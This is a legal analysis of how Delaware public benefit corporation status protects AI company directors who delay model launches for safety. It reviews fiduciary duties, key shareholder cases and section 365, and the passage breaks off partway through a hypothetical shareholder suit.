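# Public benefit corporation status as legal protection for AI company directors who put safety before profit

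## Directors, shareholder suits and the public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public benefit and whose directors must weigh that benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT, are both PBCs under the law of Delaware, the US state where most large American companies are incorporated. The form matters to AI safety because safety work can cost shareholders money. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from time on the market with the best model, but that more time for testing makes its researchers more confident that a launch is safe. Directors make the final decision, and corporate law determines what shareholders can do to them in response.

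### Who runs a corporation, and who can complain

Shareholders own a corporation's shares but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, and the board takes the largest decisions and picks the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Shareholders can also vote directors out or take them to court. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account of the company's own governance, these rights to "elect, remove, and sue directors" belong to shareholders alone. A customer or a member of the public who thinks that a board is behaving recklessly has none of them. (Such a person may still sue the company over an injury, but that claim concerns what the company did to them, not how the directors did their job.)

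A company's own rules are in its charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, which the founders file with the state and which binds directors and shareholders. The charter sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. In this report, "charter" always means this certificate, not the statement of principles that OpenAI publishes under the title "OpenAI Charter".

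Delaware law imposes two fiduciary duties on directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, by reading the papers, asking questions and taking advice where they need it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and without self-interest. A director who votes to launch a model without opening the test results may have breached the duty of care. If he votes to launch because his own firm has a contract that depends on it, he may have breached the duty of loyalty, which is much more serious for him.

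Judges seldom ask whether a board's decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors decided properly if they informed themselves, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. A shareholder who wants a judge to review the merits must first show that one of those conditions was not met. If a board reads the reports on a new model, hears from its engineers and votes to delay the launch for three months, a judge will not ask whether one month would have been enough.

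If a bad decision harms the company, the legal claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. Because the board members may be the ones at fault, a shareholder can sue on the corporation's behalf in what is called a derivative suit. A shareholder who believes that the three-month delay lost the market to a rival could bring one against the directors, and any damages would go to the company rather than the shareholder. Delaware requires the shareholder to have held shares when the directors made the decision, and either to have asked the board to sue or to show why asking would have been pointless. Shareholders can also sue directly over harm to themselves, for example when they think the directors sold the company too cheaply.

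The last of these devices is the exculpation clause, a charter term that frees directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under such a clause, directors who approved the delay after a careless ten-minute discussion would owe nothing, but a director who pressed for it because he held shares in the rival would still have to pay. The clause removes only damages, so a court can still order a board to stop what it is doing.

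All of this applies to ordinary corporations too. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the subchapter that created the form, subjects PBCs to the general corporation law except where its own rules differ. So any protection that PBC status gives a safety-minded board adds to the protection the board would have had anyway.

### What the PBC form changes

PBC status changes whose interests directors must consider. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) say the ultimate purpose of these directors' decisions is shareholder value. How much room that leaves for other people's interests has long been disputed. PBC directors instead have a balancing duty: they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected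 by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in the charter.

To be a PBC, a company must identify itself as one in its charter and name at least one specific public benefit there. Under the Delaware Code, the benefit can be artistic, medical, scientific, technological or almost anything else, provided that it reaches someone other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Reducing a harm also counts, so a company could name the prevention of AI accidents as its public benefit, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI chose anything so narrow.

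Delaware's governor, Jack Markell, signed the law on 17 July 2013, and it took effect on 1 August, according to the law firm Foley Hoag (2016). The law had nothing to do with AI, and one of the early registrants was a paper company. Eighteen states had already passed similar laws, but as Sustainable Brands' *New Leaf Paper Joins 17 Firms Registering as Benefit Corps in Delaware* noted at the time, Delaware was the legal home of most venture-backed businesses and nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Founders who wanted both a stated mission and Silicon Valley money now had a standard legal form to use.

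A PBC differs from a nonprofit, though people often confuse the two. A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, and in Delaware the attorney general represents its beneficiaries. For the nonprofit that founded OpenAI, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the attorney general's statement in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. A PBC has shareholders who expect a return, and no public official represents its beneficiaries in the same way. Attorneys general are the primary regulators of nonprofits but not of PBCs, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain stressed in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

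PBC status is separate from being a "B Corp", a private certification that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies meeting its standards. The certification alone does not change directors' duties. The two overlap because B Lab came to require Delaware companies to adopt the PBC form, or another benefit corporation form, to keep their certification, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Capital markets embrace a novel corporate form* explains. Earlier, when 1,161 companies were certified, G&A Institute noted that most of them were not benefit corporations.

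Listed PBCs are still rare. Morrison Foerster reports that only one joined a national stock exchange between 2013 and 2019. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, counted nineteen by the end of 2023, excluding SPACs (shell companies that list in order to buy a private firm). In 2026 the law firm Weil put the number of Delaware PBCs trading, or planning to trade soon, at nearly two dozen. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) gives as examples the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all far smaller than the AI companies. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at an offer price that valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains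 since* (2026). The form's record on public markets therefore comes from companies with much less at stake, and it is weak evidence of how a board will behave when a delayed launch could cost billions.

Private investors do not seem to avoid the form. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, assembled data on every Delaware PBC and found that PBCs raise venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary corporations. Part of the gap comes from investors with a social purpose. Investment in PBCs rose when venture firms raised "impact" funds and fell after states passed laws against that kind of investing. The gap therefore does not show that shareholders in general are happy to see directors trade away profit. Ortutay reported that shareholders tend not to prefer the structure, because it gives the board more power.

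### The AI developers with PBC status

Anthropic's founders set it up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC), an unusual structure. Because a PBC does not make the yearly public tax filings that a nonprofit must, its early charters were not easy to find. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained copies from the state and put them in an online folder, where the programmer Simon Willison found them. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 version, which committed the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions changed the ending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives the current purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for "the long-term benefit of humanity".

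OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement that set the state's terms for not opposing the change, places the PBC's mission in Article III of its charter and requires it to be identical to the nonprofit's. That mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted from the nonprofit's founding papers in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the work that people do.

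Elon Musk's xAI had the equivalent status in Nevada and later gave it up. Google, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary corporations.

Neither stated purpose mentions safety. Anthropic's only implies it through the word "responsible", in a phrase that also commits the company to developing advanced AI. OpenAI's is even broader. A board that delayed a model could argue that it served either purpose, and so could a board that launched early to bring a medical tool to patients or to keep a less careful rival from taking the lead. The text would give a judge little basis for deciding which board was right.

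PBC status also affected shareholders' influence in opposite ways at the two companies, so their reasons for choosing it are likely to differ. For Anthropic the obvious alternative was an ordinary corporation, and compared with that, PBC status left the board less bound by shareholders' interests. OpenAI already had a stricter structure. According to the comparison in Not For Private Gain, that structure subordinated profit to the charitable mission in all decisions. After the restructuring this remained true only of safety and security decisions, so becoming a PBC gave shareholders' interests more weight than before.

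### Permission and obligation

Anthropic and OpenAI have described the form in three different ways: as a permission to balance interests, a duty to balance them, and a duty to advance the mission. Anthropic's account of its governance says Delaware law "expressly permits" PBC directors to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, which gives the board "legal latitude". But its registration statement told prospective shareholders that the company is "required to balance" them. OpenAI's *Our structure* goes further and says that a PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, is "required to advance its stated mission". A director who wants to delay a dangerous model needs only the permission. If the director would rather launch, the permission doesn't help anyone else, and even a duty to balance may do little, since a board can weigh safety and then decide against it.

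A founder might have two reasons for choosing the form. The *protective motive* is the wish to let directors put safety before profit without incurring liability. A founder with this motive trusts the board but worries about the shareholders. The *binding motive* is the wish to require directors to put safety before profit and to give someone the power to enforce that duty. A founder with this motive also worries about the board, including the board as it may be in ten years, with different members and far more money at stake. Enforcement matters as much as the duty itself, because a duty that nobody can enforce leaves directors about as free as a permission does.

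A company can want both to bind its board and to protect it, and the legal form it chooses may not serve its motive. A founder might sincerely want to bind the board but pick a structure that only protects it. OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security issues. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required that term, so it may not show that OpenAI itself wanted to bind its board.

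PBC status therefore raises two questions. Does it give directors more freedom to choose safety over profit than directors of an ordinary corporation already have? And does it require them to choose safety when they would rather not?

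## What directors of an ordinary corporation risk by putting safety before profit

Directors of an ordinary corporation are already well protected when they make most safety decisions. Courts have very rarely held directors liable for failing to maximize profit. Directors are at risk when they admit that a decision will hurt shareholders, or when they sell the company.

### Decisions with a business reason

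The classic example of judges leaving a board alone is Shlensky v. Wrigley, which an Illinois appeals court decided in 1968. The Chicago Cubs were the only one of the twenty major league teams that played no night games at home, and they lost money on baseball from 1961 to 1965. A minority shareholder blamed the losses on poor attendance at day games and sued the directors for damages and an order to install lights. He alleged that Philip Wrigley, the president and owner of about 80 per cent of the shares, considered baseball a "daytime sport" and feared that night games would harm the neighbourhood. According to the complaint, Wrigley had admitted that he had no interest in whether the team would earn more from night games.

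The shareholder lost without a trial. The judges suggested a business reason for Wrigley's decision: if the neighbourhood declined, fans might stay away and the ballpark might lose value. They left the choice to the directors, without ruling on whether Wrigley was right, because nothing in the complaint amounted to fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The shareholder had also failed to allege that night games would leave the company better off after the extra costs. The Cubs were a Delaware corporation, and the court drew on Delaware decisions as well as its own.

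Delaware's judges are just as deferential. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), J. Travis Laster, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes without a jury, considered the opposite complaint to the Cubs fan's. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, said that the company's directors had put profit before preventing the harm that Facebook and Instagram did. His complaint cited internal research that linked Instagram to mental health problems in teenagers, and noted that the $5 billion the board said it had spent on safety was far less than the $44 billion it had spent buying back shares in 2021. He argued that most shareholders own shares in many companies, so a company that damages the wider economy hurts them too, and directors should have to take that into account.

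Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, not as owners of a wider portfolio. A shareholder in an AI developer organized as an ordinary corporation therefore cannot force its board to slow down by arguing that an accident would hurt their other investments.

But the ruling does not stop a board from choosing to slow down. Laster wrote that directors "can and should" consider effects on society when judging the company's long-term value, since a company that becomes a pariah will not stay valuable. Meta had made a similar concession, arguing that directors may look beyond their shareholders but need not, according to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result unsurprising but criticises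 some of Laster's broad phrasing for casting doubt on a board's freedom to reduce harm to society voluntarily.

One of Laster's examples shows how much money directors can give up under this approach. A company was selling part of its business in a deal worth about $700 a share. Before the sale, the directors used a contractual right to buy back retired employees' shares for $162.46 each, which left $60 million more for the other shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court found no breach of duty. In Laster's view, the business judgment rule would also have protected the directors if they had let the retirees keep their shares because they believed that current staff would see this, work harder and stay longer.

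Directors can normally defend a safety delay as good for the company. A board that holds a model back for three months can say that injured users might sue, that a public failure would drive away business customers, or that an accident would bring stricter regulation. It does not have to prove that any of this would have happened. The business judgment rule protects the decision if informed directors with no personal stake honestly believe the delay will benefit the company in the long run. Spending on safety research is even easier to defend because it may lead to a better product.

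A safety measure may have no business reason, though, because a company does not bear all the harm it might cause. Suppose that a delay would cost $2 billion and would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the delay is worth it for the world as a whole. But shareholders in a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion. Their expected loss from the accident is at most $1 billion, so the delay would cost them more than it saves them. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and this was McRitchie's point about Meta.

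A court is unlikely to do this calculation for a board, because nobody knows the odds or the damage. Directors who honestly believed the odds were somewhat higher would have a business reason to delay. A board that did the calculation itself, accepted the result and delayed anyway would not have that reason.

### Admitting the sacrifice

After his company's best year, which brought profits of nearly $60 million and left a surplus of almost $112 million, Henry Ford decided to stop paying special dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and build a much larger plant. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court put the income lost through the price cut at $48 million or more. Ford could have said that cheaper cars and bigger factories would increase profits later. Instead, his testimony gave the judges the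 impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. The law professor M. Todd Henderson, whom Kawaguchi quotes, called it "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant".

The judges replied, in an often-quoted sentence, that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors can choose how to pursue that end, they said, but cannot replace it with another. Yet they left nearly all of Ford's plan alone. They refused to block the expansion, because the larger business might prove profitable and "the judges are not business experts". They did uphold an order to pay a large special dividend, since the company had far more cash than its plans required. Ford owned 58 per cent of the shares, so most of the dividend went to him.

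How much weight the famous sentence deserves is still disputed. Rhee (2023) calls it a gratuitous remark, and the case would probably have come out the same way without it, since the old rules on dividends already let a court step in when directors withheld profits arbitrarily. The decision also comes from Michigan, so it does not bind Delaware courts. The judges declined to interfere with Ford's factory, despite his candour. That part of the decision may be more useful to an AI company, because delaying a product or spending heavily on testing is an operating decision, like building a factory.

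Delaware's nearest equivalent is eBay v. Newmark (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster ran craigslist, a classified advertising website that carried most advertisements for free. Together they held a majority of the shares. eBay owned 28.4 per cent and had started a competing site. The Delaware court's opinion describes three measures the two men took in response. They staggered the board's elections so that eBay could no longer be sure of a seat. They issued themselves new shares on terms that cut eBay's holding to 24.9 per cent. They also adopted a "poison pill", which lets existing shareholders buy new shares almost free if someone acquires too large a stake, making such a purchase ruinous.

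Newmark and Buckmaster said the pill would protect craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths, when eBay might buy control from their heirs and start charging. Chancellor William Chandler admired the culture but rejected the defence. The pair had set the company up as a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, so they had to promote its value for all its shareholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the court cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the staggered board stand.

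eBay v. Newmark is weaker evidence that Delaware directors must maximise profit than lawyers often suggest. It concerned a poison pill, which judges examine much more closely than an ordinary business decision because directors can use one to protect their own jobs. Directors have to show that a pill is reasonable, and Chandler found that Newmark and Buckmaster had adopted theirs to punish eBay. eBay had not challenged craigslist's free advertisements. Chandler also wrote that, under the business judgment rule, a court will not question a rational view that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders.

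eBay v. Newmark might well count against an AI developer that used a poison pill to keep out a buyer it considered reckless. Chandler did leave a little room for such a defense. He discussed an earlier case in which Delaware's courts had let the directors of Time, the magazine publisher, defend its journalistic independence against a takeover. But he called this "a muted embrace" and said that such a culture has to be worth something to shareholders. A developer could try to show that customers pay more for its models because they trust its testing. It would need evidence, which Newmark and Buckmaster had made no serious attempt to provide.

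Directors who said they had delayed a model for humanity's sake, at shareholders' expense, could face a claim that they breached their duty of loyalty. Laster explains that directors act in good faith only if they are trying to increase the company's value for its shareholders. Admitting another aim would give a plaintiff evidence against the presumption that normally protects them. If a court found bad faith, they would also lose the protection of the exculpation clause and could owe damages personally. Another board could safely make the same delay if it recorded that it expected a botched launch to cost more than a late one.

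Still, none of these four cases ended with a director paying damages. The Cubs and Meta cases never got to trial, Ford's company paid a dividend, and the court struck down two of the craigslist directors' three measures. It is uncertain whether a court would make directors pay for the profits lost through an openly altruistic safety delay, so a careful lawyer would advise against one.

### Selling the company

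Shareholders who are bought out for cash do not share in any long-run benefit to the company. For such sales, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Revlon* (1986) that directors selling control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders.

Revlon, the cosmetics company, was resisting a takeover by Pantry Pride. Its board had earlier exchanged notes, a form of debt, for some of the company's shares, and the notes had since lost value. When Pantry Pride's bid reached $56.25 a share, the board accepted $57.25 from the investment firm Forstmann Little, which also promised to support the price of the notes. In return, the board gave Forstmann an option to buy valuable assets and other terms that ended the bidding, although Pantry Pride had said it would top any Forstmann offer. The court held that the directors' role had changed from defending the company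 to getting shareholders the best price, and that they had breached their duty of loyalty by looking after the noteholders instead.

Laster explains that a company that carries on can treat its lenders generously because it will want to borrow again, and its shareholders will share in the benefit. Once Revlon's board had decided to sell the company for cash, shareholders could no longer benefit in this way because they would be giving up their shares. It made no difference that many noteholders had been shareholders a few weeks earlier and probably still were.

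The same reasoning rules out most safety arguments. One buyer might offer $100 billion in cash for an AI developer and plan to close its safety team, while another offers $90 billion and promises to keep the team. The directors of an ordinary corporation may take the lower bid if they doubt that the higher bidder can raise the money or get regulatory approval, because an offer that collapses is worth little. But fear of what the higher bidder would do with the models, however sincere, does not justify taking the lower bid, because the harm would come after the shareholders had sold their shares.

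Directors can avoid the problem by not selling. In Unocal, decided shortly before Revlon, the court allowed a board to resist a bid it considered inadequate, and to consider employees, customers and perhaps the community in doing so, as long as it aimed to protect the company and its shareholders. A developer that wants to stay independent therefore has some freedom to refuse a bid. That freedom may not help a company that is running out of money, and a failing AI developer might be the one whose models most need a careful owner.

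### The argument that PBC protection is redundant

The legal scholars Einer Elhauge and Lynn Stout hold that directors of ordinary corporations already have wide discretion to sacrifice profit. Justin Blount and Kwabena Offei-Danso for that reason call the benefit corporation a solution to a non-existent problem. The argument is strong because a judge who accepts any rational explanation of how a decision will benefit the company in the long run cannot easily tell whether the directors believe it. In articles that Laster discusses, Jeffrey Gordon and John Coffee came to similar conclusions about directors who give weight to harm outside the company. Gordon argued that the business judgment rule would protect them, and Coffee added that exculpation clauses would help if the directors were independent and had a credible rationale.

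Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, disagrees. In a 2015 article that Laster quotes, he accused advocates of corporate social responsibility of pretending that Delaware directors have a freedom they lack. Within the limits of their discretion, Strine wrote, directors must make shareholders' welfare their "sole end", and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He did not think this a happy state of affairs. If society wants companies to do less harm, he argued, it should regulate them, or pass laws that give the people affected rights they can enforce. (After leaving the bench he became more sympathetic to changing corporate law itself.)

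Much of this disagreement disappears once one separates the standard of conduct, which is what directors should do, from the standard of review, which is what a court will check. Strine is right about the standard of conduct. The judges in Dodge, Revlon, eBay and McRitchie all described the directors' goal in terms of shareholders, and none accepted public benefit as its equal. The scholars are right that the standard of review is usually lenient enough for a board to give up a lot of profit without anyone stopping it. The shareholder who sued Wrigley alleged that he had made an admission almost as damaging as Ford's, and the court still supplied a business reason for his decision.

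The argument that PBC status is redundant mostly holds for an ordinary safety delay. A board with competent lawyers can delay a model, explain why the delay is good business, and expect to win if shareholders sue. A founder may still reasonably want PBC status so as not to rely on judges' deference. The argument fails for a cash sale of the company, where courts do enforce the duty to shareholders, and it is weak when directors want to say openly that they are sacrificing profit for safety.

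An ordinary corporation can get some of the same protection through its charter. Laster pointed out that Delaware law allows a company to tailor its directors' duties there, so McRitchie's preferred duty was available to any company whose founders wanted it. Practical Securities Law's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies to PBCs* suggests that a charter might also modify the Revlon rule, but warns that there may be limits. With PBC status, the legislature has already written the rule, so the company does not have to rely on a court accepting a clause it drafted itself.

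### What PBC status can still add

The most common benefit of PBC status is probably that directors can speak candidly. In an ordinary corporation, directors who care about people outside the company have a reason to express that concern as worry about reputation and legal risk. This is often honest, since safety and profit overlap, but a board makes worse decisions if it discusses only the part of a danger that shareholders would pay for, which in the earlier example is $1 billion out of $5 billion. PBC directors can put the whole figure in the minutes. AI companies also make many public statements about humanity's interests, and a plaintiff could quote these much more easily against the directors of an ordinary corporation than against those of a PBC.

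Fewer suits may be a benefit too, though probably a smaller one. Even a suit the directors win takes years of their time and a lot of money. eBay sued in April 2008 and got its judgment in September 2010, after a trial. But the Cubs and Meta won without a trial, so ordinary corporations can get rid of weak claims fairly early. PBC status should help most when a plaintiff has direct evidence that the board knowingly gave up profit, because an ordinary board's defence is hardest then.

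Delaware amended its corporation law in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21, but the amendment does not resolve the problem of motive. It mainly concerns conflicted transactions, in which a director, an officer or a controlling shareholder has a personal interest. Approval by informed people with no such interest now protects most of these transactions from challenge. A board that delays a model usually has nothing personal to gain, so it has no conflict of interest for the amendment to address. The amendment also does not make humanity's welfare a proper goal for an ordinary corporation, or release directors from the Revlon rule when they sell to an outsider for cash.

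The amendment may make it slightly less risky for directors of ordinary corporations to write candidly about putting safety before profit. It narrowed the records that shareholders can inspect before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders now have a harder time obtaining a director's private emails at that stage, though they could still get them once a suit is under way.

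PBC status most clearly gives directors more freedom in a sale of control. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery held that the Revlon rule does not bind PBC directors, as Practical Securities Law reports. A PBC's board choosing between the $90 billion and $100 billion offers could therefore consider what each buyer would do with the models. An ordinary board cannot lawfully choose between them on that basis unless its charter allows it.

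## What the Delaware statute requires of directors and what it excuses

A PBC director's special duties and protections come almost entirely from section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, which has three subsections. The first requires directors to balance three interests. The other two make it very hard to hold directors liable for how they balance them.

The Delaware statute gives directors both an obligation and discretion, but it protects the discretion much more strongly than it enforces the obligation. B Lab, the nonprofit behind the B Corp certificate, had asked for a form of company that had to behave as a good citizen. Frederick Alexander, who then chaired the committee that recommends changes to Delaware's corporation law, recalls in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (2016) that the committee's first reaction was "far from positive". Members thought that regulation was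 a better way to protect society. They also feared that the new form would give boards too much discretion, which managers could abuse when fighting off a takeover. The governor and the secretary of state encouraged the committee to reconsider, and Alexander went on to help draft the law.

### Section 365(a): three interests and no weights

Under Section 365(a), the board "shall" balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit in its charter. This duty is mandatory, but the Delaware Code does not define balancing or specify how to weigh the three interests. A director who thinks public safety should count for nine-tenths of a launch decision is balancing, and so is one who thinks it should count for one-tenth.

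The public benefit does not take priority over the directors' other obligations either, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a practice note for lawyers. Anthropic's directors do not have to rank either revenue or "the long-term benefit of humanity" above the other.

The interests of people "materially affected" are especially hard to pin down. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo mention employees, creditors, customers and suppliers. An AI developer's conduct can also affect people who have never used its models, such as a translator who loses work to them or a hospital that criminals use them to attack. Their interests can conflict. A patient waiting for a new drug may benefit if a model is released early, while the hospital would benefit if it were released later.

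Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo concede that this interest may be too broad to hold directors to account. They put more hope in the specific benefit in the charter, because it is easier to see whether directors are pursuing it. The idea works well for their example, a company that promises nutritious meals for schoolchildren, but badly for Anthropic and OpenAI, because their stated benefits are at least as broad as the interest those benefits were supposed to make more precise.

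On Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's reading, a shareholder who claims that directors failed to balance the three interests would have to allege that they stopped pursuing one of them, or pursued it so feebly that they were consciously disregarding it, or made a trade-off that no rational person would make. A board that considers safety but gives it a small weight has not failed to balance in any of these ways.

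### Section 365(b): no duty to the public, and a safe harbour

The first half of section 365(b) limits who can sue directors over the balancing duty. A PBC director owes no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. Directors owe the balancing duty to the company and its shareholders. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital cannot sue the developer's directors for failing to weigh its interests properly, even though they had to weigh the interests of outsiders like it.

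The statute also gives directors a safe harbour. When a decision involves the balancing duty, the law deems a director to have satisfied his fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The statute does not define "informed". Delaware directors generally have to consider the important information reasonably available to them, which for a launch would include the test results, the safety team's advice and an estimate of what a delay would cost. Under the business judgment rule, a shareholder who claims they failed to do this has to show gross negligence. *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), the first ruling on the safe harbour, likens gross negligence to recklessness.

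Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo explain "disinterested" using the tests that apply in ordinary corporations. A director is interested if he has a personal financial stake in the outcome, receives a benefit that other shareholders do not, or has some other reason to decide against the company's interests. A director who owns a data centre that earns a fee when the model launches would probably count as interested.

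The last condition is easy to meet. A decision fails it only if no sensible person would approve the decision. Cook equates this test with the one for corporate waste, where the company gives something up and gets nothing back.

Lawyers often call the safe harbour a business judgment rule in statutory form, as Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022) does. The description is fair, but the safe harbour goes further in two ways. First, it protects directors who openly pursue the other two interests, not only those who aim at value for shareholders. Second, directors who meet the three conditions are "deemed" to have satisfied their ordinary fiduciary duties too, so a shareholder cannot bring the same complaint again as a breach of those duties. This largely answers critics of the form who, according to Morgan Lewis' *Sustaining the Sustainable Corporation*, have argued that a duty to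 maximise shareholder value cannot legally coexist with a duty to consider other people.

The safe harbour also protects directors more than an exculpation clause, which removes only their liability for damages. If the law deems directors to have done their duty, a court has no breach to correct. A shareholder therefore cannot get damages from the directors for holding back a model or a court order forcing the board to release it.

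The business judgment rule requires good faith, but section 365(b) does not list it. Read literally, the section's safe harbour would cover a well-informed director with no financial stake who voted for a delay only to humiliate the chief executive. Leo Strine, in an article that Cook quotes, described the safe harbour as protecting a board's "good faith balancing", and a court would probably read a good-faith requirement into the section. The safe harbour also applies to a "decision", so it may not protect directors who receive a safety warning and never discuss it.

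### Section 365(c): directors' shares and bad faith

Delaware rewrote section 365(c) in July 2020, in the same act that made it easier for a company to give up PBC status. Under the first part of the new version, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest unless it would also do so in an ordinary corporation. Section 365(a) has directors balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, and directors often own stock in their companies, so a critic could otherwise say that those directors have a stake in one side. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) presents the rule as a clarification, and it may not have changed any results.

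The 2020 act reversed the default in the rest of the subsection. A director's failure to balance the required interests now does not count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Under the earlier rule, which appears in the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), directors had this protection only if the company's charter included it.

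The rule in section 365(c) applies to exculpation clauses, which do not cover bad faith, and to indemnification, where the company pays a director's legal costs and, in some cases, what he owes. The section allows an exculpation clause to cover a failure to balance, but it does not remove damages by itself, because the company must still have such a clause in its charter. If it does, a shareholder suing directors who have no conflict will have to seek a court order instead of money, as Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo explain.

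This protection may be broad. The phrase "no failure" seems to include deliberate failures, so directors who knowingly ignored the public benefit or shareholders' financial interests might escape damages. It is also unclear whose conflict of interest would remove the protection. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) points out that the statute could refer to the directors who made the decision or to the whole board.

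The default is wrong for a founder who wants to bind directors, but the founder could use the charter to make a failure to balance count as bad faith again. If the charter doesn't address this, the more protective rule applies, perhaps without anyone having thought about it.

### Officers

Section 365 mentions the board and directors but not officers, the executives who run the company day to day. This could matter at an AI developer, where a chief executive may postpone a launch without asking the board.

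Morgan Lewis describes the form as one that requires "directors and managers" to balance, which is broader than section 365. Section 362(a) gives this broader view some support, because it says a PBC "shall be managed" in a balanced way without specifying by whom. A chief executive could therefore argue that weighing safety against revenue is part of her job. But that argument concerns only her duties, and the safe harbour, which determines how hard it is to sue her, still protects "a director".

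Later changes to Delaware law also suggest that the safe harbour covers only directors. Exculpation clauses could also cover only directors in 2020, as the provision reprinted in House Bill 341 shows. Legislators have since allowed these clauses to cover officers in some suits, as the current wording quoted by Cook shows, but they did not add officers to section 365. A court could still extend the safe harbour to officers by analogy. It would have little to guide it, because case law on the duties of PBC directors and officers is scarce, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

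A cautious chief executive would ask the board to approve an expensive delay. If the directors inform themselves and vote for it, she is carrying out their decision. If she also sits on the board, the safe harbour covers her vote as a director, but it may not cover any weeks when she held the model back on her own authority.

### A three-month delay in court

Suppose that an AI developer has annual revenue of $60 billion and a new model that would raise it by 10 per cent. That is $6 billion a year, or $500 million a month. The safety team asks for three more months of tests, and the board agrees. The delay costs $1.5 billion in revenue, assuming that customers do not simply buy later. (The loss of profit would be smaller, because the company would have had to pay for the computers that run the model.)

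The directors read the test reports, and none has a stake in a rival. The charter includes an exculpation clause. They write in the minutes that the tests will protect the public and that they do not expect shareholders to ever get the $1.5 billion back.

If the developer is an ordinary corporation, that sentence is a serious problem. A shareholder who held stock at the time of the vote inspects the minutes, finds the sentence and brings a derivative suit. She has not asked the board to sue its own members, so she must show that the directors could not have judged such a request fairly. She argues that they could not because they might have to pay damages themselves.

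The plaintiff has a weak claim that the directors were careless, because they were well informed, and the exculpation clause would remove damages for carelessness anyway. She cannot show self-interest either, because they had nothing personal to gain. Her case depends on showing that they did not act in good faith, because they wrote down that they expected shareholders to lose by the delay.

The directors ask the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge must accept the facts in her complaint and draw reasonable inferences in her favour, so the case might well survive. The directors could still win later, for example by showing that they had also worried about lawsuits and regulation. If they lost, they could personally owe the company some or all of the lost profit.

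Now suppose that the developer is a PBC and that nothing else is different. The outcome can change at four points.

1. **Bringing the suit.** Because the shareholder is complaining about how the board balanced the three interests, she must meet an ownership threshold. Someone with a few shares could have sued the directors of the ordinary corporation, but cannot sue these.

2. **Asking the board first.** She can no longer easily claim that the directors might have to pay. They have no conflict of interest, so under section 365(c) a failure to balance would not count as bad faith, and the exculpation clause would cover it. A judge is therefore more likely to find that she should have asked the board to sue. The case may end there.

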